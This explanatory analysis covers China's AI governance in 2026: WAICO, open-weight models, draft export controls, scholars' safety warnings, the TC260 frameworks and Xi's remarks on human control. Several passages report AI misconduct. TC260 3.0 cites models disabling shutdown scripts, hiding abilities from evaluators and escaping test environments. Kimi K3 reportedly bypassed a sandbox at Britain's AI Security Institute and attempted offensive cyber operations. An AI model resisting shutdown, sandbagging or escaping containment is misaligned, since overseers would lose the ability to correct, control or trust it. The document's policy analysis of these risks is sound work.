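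In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded about a decade earlier. The bank offered finance, and in their view WAICO mainly offers access to models. But as they point out, anyone can already download the models, so it is hard to see what a government gains by joining. Three months later, China gave governments one reason to join by promising WAICO members easier access to technology under its new export rules.

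WAICO also fits awkwardly with China's support for the UN. In 2024 Wang called for a mechanism within the UN framework in which all countries take part, but WAICO has only 29 founders, about a fifth of the number of countries that co-sponsored the resolution. However, signing a treaty is a bigger step than co-sponsoring a resolution, and other countries may join later.

### Open-weight models as a public good

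China's most valuable contribution to other countries is probably its open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and modify. Xinhua presents them as a way to close the "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries. Its article *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Guangming Online, 2026) put the Chinese share of downloads on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing platform, at 41 percent over the past year. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

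Chinese companies have practical as well as generous motives for releasing their models openly. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power. Firms that are short of chips can let outside developers run and improve their models, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to any model with public weights. Reputation is another motive. A manager at the Chinese company Zhipu said the company had to be open to enter the American market, because customers there would not trust a service it ran itself.

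The same openness helps attackers. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cites a US–UK government analysis that found Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The analysis rated leading Chinese models well behind the best American ones at these operations. Webster suggests this lag may reassure Beijing, since any serious danger would probably appear in an American model first. That would give officials time to react to the next Chinese release, but they could not recall weights already downloaded.

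Chinese experts have proposed limits on the open release of AI technology. At a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Basic open-source technology would require a simple filing, frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and core technology that affects national security would in principle not be released openly. Officials from the Ministry of Commerce discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. On 1 October, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models would probably not remain free to download.

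### What the export controls cover

Two weeks later the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). They proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power, and invited comments until 15 November. The bans and licences were still a draft, but a duty to register before exporting any of the listed technologies took effect immediately, on 16 October. It applies to firms that sell a technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign ownership.

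The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained the draft in a question-and-answer text the same day. How a model is treated depends largely on how it reaches foreign users. Many use an API, which lets their own software query a model on the developer's servers.

| Route abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology that is already open-source or published | No control |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
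| Access through an API, app or website | No control |
| Local deployment abroad of a restricted model | Licence, possibly automatic on the firm's own overseas cloud |

Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reported that the draft would also ban exports of services based on models trained on China's "core data", and of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The ban would also cover AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code. AI-assisted tools for finding software vulnerabilities would need a licence.

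These rules fall far short of closing China's open models. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing. Stan (2026) reported the same in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke sensibly concluded that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the outflow but is not doing so.

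The ministry gives safety as its first reason for the AI controls and mentions keeping AI under human control. Safety explains the ban on malware technology better than it explains other parts of the draft. A firm that installs a restricted model for one foreign customer needs a licence, while a firm that posts the same model online for everyone gets one automatically. If misuse were the main worry, the online release should face the stricter rule, because nobody can withdraw it.

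The thresholds, too, look more like protection of a technological lead than protection from accidents, although the ministries may want both. Yuyuan Tantian mentions more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and performance among the world's top ten. Kimi K3 would exceed the limit on parameters, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, would not. The top-ten test measures a model's lead over its competitors, so a model that can help someone attack a power grid would no longer meet it once ten better ones existed, even though the model would be no safer. The spokesperson also said that the ministries would remove technologies from the catalogue as they became outdated.

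China's own export controls also weaken its complaint about other countries' restrictions. The spokesperson defended them by saying that every major economy has export controls of some kind. If so, controls are not unjust in themselves, and the dispute is about which ones are. Yuyuan Tantian answers that Washington discriminates between countries, while China regulates particular technologies without targeting anyone.

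This distinction has some merit, but the ministry blurred it by promising "more convenience and support" for exports that WAICO members need for capacity-building, technology sharing and joint rule-making. It did not say how much easier these exports would be. Still, the promise gives members an advantage over non-members, and if that advantage grows, WAICO could come to resemble the exclusive groups that China opposed in 2023.

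### Help or dependence

Critics think China's real aim is influence. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the 2026 conference, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China calls the popularity of Chinese open models a rare chance to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. She says China's earlier attempts to set up bodies for technology governance have not been very successful. She considers WAICO's offer more attractive than most, but wants to see a broader range of countries sign up before she believes it is gaining ground.

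Cheung and Wang quote a Chinese scholar whose view supports the critics' argument. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, expects countries that adopt China's open models to also accept its technical standards and governance norms. He approves of this and calls it "using technology to carry rules". Zhang does not speak for the government, but the mechanism is plausible because engineers tend to keep using the tools and tests they already know.

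Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, doubts that China would put equality ahead of its political preferences. Her example is Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data and minority languages to rely less on Chinese models. Beijing's promise to respect other cultures in AI would seem to cover that project, but she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting it. She also thinks American officials underestimate how appealing China's offer sounds to countries with no frontier laboratory, which make up most of the world.

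Yao replies that cooperation should not create new dependence. The Fudan team wants projects to go beyond selling equipment and running short courses, and to build local computing power, local-language models and local capacity to test for safety. Its main example is Malaysia, where the company Skyvast Cloud runs DeepSeek's models on Chinese chips. A national platform there has also adapted models from Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) while keeping data under Malaysian control.

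Partner governments have mostly responded through their own AI projects and investment. Singapore's national AI programme based a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has repeatedly criticised large technology companies for monopolising AI, and his government plans to invest 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) in it over four years. These governments seem to want more than one supplier and some control over what they buy, which does not amount to endorsing China's leadership.

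A government's dependence on China will vary with the technology it adopts. A government that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, so open weights are safer for the user than an API that a company can switch off. Chinese scholars use the same argument against relying on foreign closed models. But a downloaded model soon becomes outdated, and the next one may need a licence from China's Ministry of Commerce. Malaysia also needs Chinese chips, and the draft controls cover technology for designing AI chips and connecting them in large clusters.

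## Safety warnings from Chinese scholars and officials

The commerce ministry put safety first among its reasons for the draft controls on AI exports. By then, Chinese scholars had been warning about advanced AI for years, often more bluntly than officials. They disagree about how serious the danger is, and some suspect the warnings serve other countries' interests.

### Calls for limits on the most capable systems

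In May 2024 several scholars based in China were among the 25 people who wrote a paper in *Science* on extreme risks from AI. They included Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. A week later Xue's school, Tsinghua SPPM, published a Chinese translation on its website in *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024).

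The paper warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, which could end in human extinction. It estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety, and called on large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Developers would have to show that their plans kept risks within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices already do. Strict rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities, and would relax if progress slowed.

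Yao, Zhang, Xue and their co-authors wanted outside auditors to have access to frontier models from the start of development. In China, this would close a gap in the CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI. A government that puts development first might accept an automatic trigger for restrictions while its own models are weak, because few restrictions would apply to it. The trigger would restrict it much more after its models caught up.

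Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called more directly for slower development. In an interview with China Daily, *Superintelligence development* (13 February 2026), he argued that safety must be the first priority for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every respect. He said developers should not lower safeguards for fear of weakening a model, and that it is "better to slow down a bit" than to risk something irreversible. He thought the usual way of teaching models human values, by having people rate their answers, would probably fail with a superintelligent system.

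Zeng limited this argument to superintelligence. He described AGI as a tool with broad prospects, and thought developers could handle privacy leaks and disinformation through repeated rounds of attack, defence and testing. His argument is therefore compatible with support for AI+, since uses such as a hospital's diagnostic model do not involve building superintelligence. It would conflict with a development-first policy at the few laboratories trying to build much more capable systems. State media published the interview, which shows that a Chinese scientist can publicly call for slowing down, but not that the leadership agrees.

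### Doubts about who defines the danger

Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua, is more suspicious of the warnings. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong asks why governments sign declarations about a shared threat to human survival and then go straight back to competing. Dong argues that defining the risk has itself become a way to compete. American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe prefers to discuss ethics, where it can extend its experience in data protection. Dong applies the same analysis to China, which challenges Western dominance by describing AI safety as a "global public good".

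This gives Chinese policymakers a reason to distrust foreign requests to slow down, but it doesn't show that the requests are wrong, since a company can profit from a true warning. Dong partly accepts this and still wants solid technical research and emergency plans. Dong proposes "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries try out different rules and learn from one another, instead of one global framework. That could work well for chatbots or hiring software, but it is a poor fit for a system that escapes human control, because the country with the weakest rules might cause a disaster for everyone else before anyone had learned much.

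Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, object to comparing AI to nuclear weapons in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*. They name Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer and another author of the *Science* paper, among those who want to control AI as governments control nuclear technology. They consider AI closer to solar power. They argue that AI depends on open research and is valuable only when many people use it, so nuclear-style secrecy would slow innovation and widen the gap between countries with and without AI.

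They also think the risks differ in kind. A nuclear inspector knows what to look for but not where it is. With AI, neither regulators nor developers know what could go wrong, so rules copied from the nuclear case might miss the most serious dangers.

Of the scholars discussed here, Su and Jia offer the most support for putting development first, because they treat openness and wide adoption as conditions for AI's benefits. However, their point about shared ignorance could support the opposite conclusion, since not knowing what a new model might do is a reason to test it before publishing its weights. They do leave room for control over the components that allow AI to spread. Advanced chips seem to be among these, which is awkward for China's complaint about American export controls.

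Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a 58-page report of 24 November 2025 from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT. CAICT ranked AI risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as a medium priority. It rated loss of control over AGI as medium to low, because it considered this extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, but it still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

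The ranking suits a government that wants to spread AI quickly, since it directs attention to problems in products already on the market. But it weighs likelihood heavily. If a loss of control would do 10,000 times as much damage as a data leak but was 1,000 times less likely, its expected damage would still be ten times greater.

CAICT took misuse more seriously. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts.

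### Three versions of a safety framework

The standards committee TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* described version 1.0 as China's first such framework, with substantial treatment of frontier risks. In 2024, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

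In version 2.0, from September 2025, TC260 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" one of its principles. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe several practical additions:

- developers should keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training
- people should keep the final decision at critical stages
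- systems should have "circuit breakers" for extreme situations
- assessors should look harder at flaws that spread from open-source models into products built on them

TC260 warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Better assessment was a weak response to this serious problem because it does nothing about models that criminals have already downloaded.

TC260 stopped treating loss of control as only a future risk in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026. The committee cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps beyond people's ability to predict or direct it. Safety researchers in the West worry about the same kinds of behaviour.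 These developments also weaken the case for CAICT's ranking, which depended on such events being far off.

The committee gives much more space to agents than before, including an appendix on managing their risks. It also offers guidance on model research and development.

The statement of principles in TC260's safety document is less clear about priorities. In a single sentence, TC260 endorses equal emphasis on development and security, calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), and makes preventing risk both the starting point and the goal. That sentence provides official wording for the development-first label, but it supports the equal-emphasis reading nearly as well.

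TC260 also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. The framework treats a long-standing worry about dependence on foreign technology as a matter of *anquan* (safety or security). A Chinese laboratory could reduce this risk by obtaining more chips, but using them to train a more autonomous model could increase another of the framework's risks.

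### Xi, the security minister and the question of slowing down

The concern received its highest-level public backing from Xi at WAIC on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also called for measures "to forestall loss of control" to be constantly refined. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, wrote in DigiChina's forum that this was his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically.

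Directly after the passage on human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. This demand is compatible in principle with keeping AI under human control, since a runaway system could threaten everyone, but the two could conflict in practice. Xi did not explain how to distinguish a legitimate precaution from overstretching. If an American company refused to offer Chinese users a model that is very good at hacking, it could call the refusal a precaution against misuse, and Beijing could call it overstretching.

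Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was more worried about other countries' AI. In a 13 September article in a CAC magazine, he warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, AsiaOne reported. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he was also concerned that hostile forces use AI to spread political rumours, that foreign intelligence agencies use it to collect data, and that Chinese users leak secrets by typing them into foreign products.

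Chen proposed a platform to monitor AI risks, stronger security reviews, and more research into chips and software. His response to danger therefore includes faster development in some areas, as the 2014 doctrine would suggest. But he also asked for laws that cover AI research and development as well as its use. Such laws could close the gap in the 2023 rules, though for reasons that have more to do with spies and hackers than with AI escaping human control.

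Two days later a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about calls by American technology leaders to slow AI development. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, neither supported nor rejected a slowdown. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said the speed of AI development made it more important to regulate AI well and strengthen safeguards promptly to keep it under control. He repeated the formula of equal emphasis and added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone.

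Guo had little reason to object if American laboratories wanted to slow down, because that would help Chinese laboratories catch up. Endorsing the idea would have raised the question of whether China would slow down too. In his answer, Guo acknowledged the danger that Zeng described in February but left out Zeng's remedy.

### Binding duties and voluntary ones

Chinese companies face many binding rules on AI, but few concern loss of control. The table compares some of the main texts.

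| Text | Legal force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Binding | Content and other harms in services to the public |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law | Binding, but with no new duties for AI developers | General support for AI development and safety |
| Rule on AI companions, 2026 | Binding | Companion services, with a ban on AI partners for minors |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidance from regulators | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour |
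| AI Safety Governance Frameworks | Voluntary | A broad range of risks, including loss of control |

The agent guidelines come closest to a rule on loss of control. In them, the CAC and other bodies name "operational loss of control" as a risk and want users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines mainly address agents in use, whereas the danger described in the *Science* paper could begin inside a laboratory.

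A voluntary framework can still influence companies. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, calls version 3.0 a yardstick regulators can use to judge companies, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Officials want companies to assess themselves, outside bodies to verify the results and regulators to make spot checks, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of a CAC technical centre admits that China still lacks regular professional testing of safety guardrails, contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components. Regulators will need those tests to judge companies against the framework.

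TC260 can also turn parts of a framework into standards. It drafted a plan to do this four months after version 1.0, and Sheehan and Singer report that standards on labelling AI-generated content were among the first to take effect. That fits their judgement that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding rules. China's rhetoric has changed more than its practice since October 2025, when they concluded that it weighed development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

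A general AI law could change that, but China does not have one. The State Council announced plans for such a law in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* saw no rush to pass one in 2025. Lawmakers have instead added AI provisions to existing laws, including the revised Cybersecurity Law, according to *AI Safety in China*.

Officials sounded more eager to legislate in 2026. According to a July editor's note in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), China intended to accelerate legislation. Progress since then has been modest. In August, according to Reuters, Sun Xiaobo promised to speed up research into broader AI legislation, which is well short of a bill. That month lawmakers reviewed a draft road safety law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) of 25 August. On 6 November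 they ratified the agreement that set up WAICO and adopted laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, but no AI law, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) of that day.

Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of the scholars' drafts of an AI law, rejects the view that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. In an essay that Concordia AI summarised in late 2025, he called for a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council, under strict conditions, suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems. This is the clearest legal answer by a Chinese scholar to the danger posed by unreleased models. Zhou concedes that China's legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

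### An association with two names

The China AI Safety and Development Association is one measure of the worried scholars' influence. Its founders launched it in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, and presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. International meetings, above all the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, gave their concerns more weight in China.

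The network's leading figures include Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development first.

The association mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it did not test models itself when Singer and colleagues studied it, although some of its members did. Singer and colleagues credit the scholars with a real victory, but think the government probably backed the scholars mostly because it wanted a seat in international discussions. The association's members also have no common view of the danger. CAICT, which is a member, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority nine months after the launch.

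Singer and colleagues suggested treating WAIC in July 2025 as an early test of the scholars' influence at home. The Global AI Governance Action Plan that China released there did not mention loss of control, but Xi did a year later. The scholars may have contributed to this change, but so may the hacking abilities of new American models, and nobody outside the leadership can tell how much each mattered. The scholars now appear to have considerable influence on official language, but still little on what a laboratory must do before it trains a model.

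### Two readings of "control"

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thinks the change in language follows the progress of Chinese AI. In DigiChina's forum, she argues that when Chinese models lagged, decision-makers considered the safety of the underlying models a distant problem and regulated applications instead. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, she says, the danger is more immediate, and China also needs to show that it shares other countries' concerns if it wants to lead. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

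An incident in August supports the part of her argument about danger. Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox, a closed testing environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese officials can no longer assume that such problems will appear only in American models.

Arcesati is more cautious. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. To her, an essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before Xi's speech seemed to favour a broad meaning that includes preserving human judgement and power. She accepts that "loss of control" probably refers to systems that misbehave, and that Xi could have meant flaws in a model's design when he mentioned "inherent" risks. But she finds it unclear whether the leaders worry about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

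TC260's version 3.0, published two months after these comments, supports Lu's reading where technical experts are concerned, because its examples of models that deceive their evaluators are not needed to justify censorship. Chen's article, which emphasises ideology, espionage and foreign hackers, fits Arcesati's broader meaning better. Different parts of the government may want different kinds of control. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from May 2026, gives a compatible account of the leadership, in which AI safety had risen much higher on the agenda but the leaders had not made up their minds about it.

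Some American observers doubt that Beijing is serious. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), an analyst named Hart said China had used earlier talks mainly to gather information about the United States and had often sent diplomats without technical expertise. She suggested watching whether technical experts attend future talks.

Domestic rules would be harder to adopt just to impress a foreign audience. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. If China required companies to test their models for deception or resistance to shutdown, including models used only internally, that would be strong evidence for Lu's reading, because the party does not need such tests to control what the public sees.
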